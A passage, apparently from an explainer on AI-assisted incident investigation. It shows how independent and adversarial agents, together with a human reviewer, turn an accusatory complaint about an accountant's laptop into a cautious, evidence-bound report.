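| "the accountant" | A second agent, which never saw the complaint blaming the accountant, finds a remote login at 13:55 | "under the accountant's account" |
| "ran a password stealer" | Two execution records agree, and the file's hash matches a known tool | "a known password-stealing program ran" |
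| "sent our passwords to the attackers" | The firewall recorded 40 kilobytes of encrypted traffic to an unidentified server | "the laptop then sent 40 kilobytes to an outside server" |

An agent assigned to argue for a rival cause now proposes that somebody else used the accountant's password. The remote login fits that explanation, but it also fits an accountant working from home. The human reviewer opens the original records, confirms the times and asks for the address from which the login came. The report can then read:

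"Windows records establish that a known password-stealing program ran under the accountant's account at 14:09. The laptop then sent 40 kilobytes of encrypted data to an outside server. The evidence does not establish who was using the account or whether any passwords left the laptop. The source of the 13:55 remote login could help identify the user."
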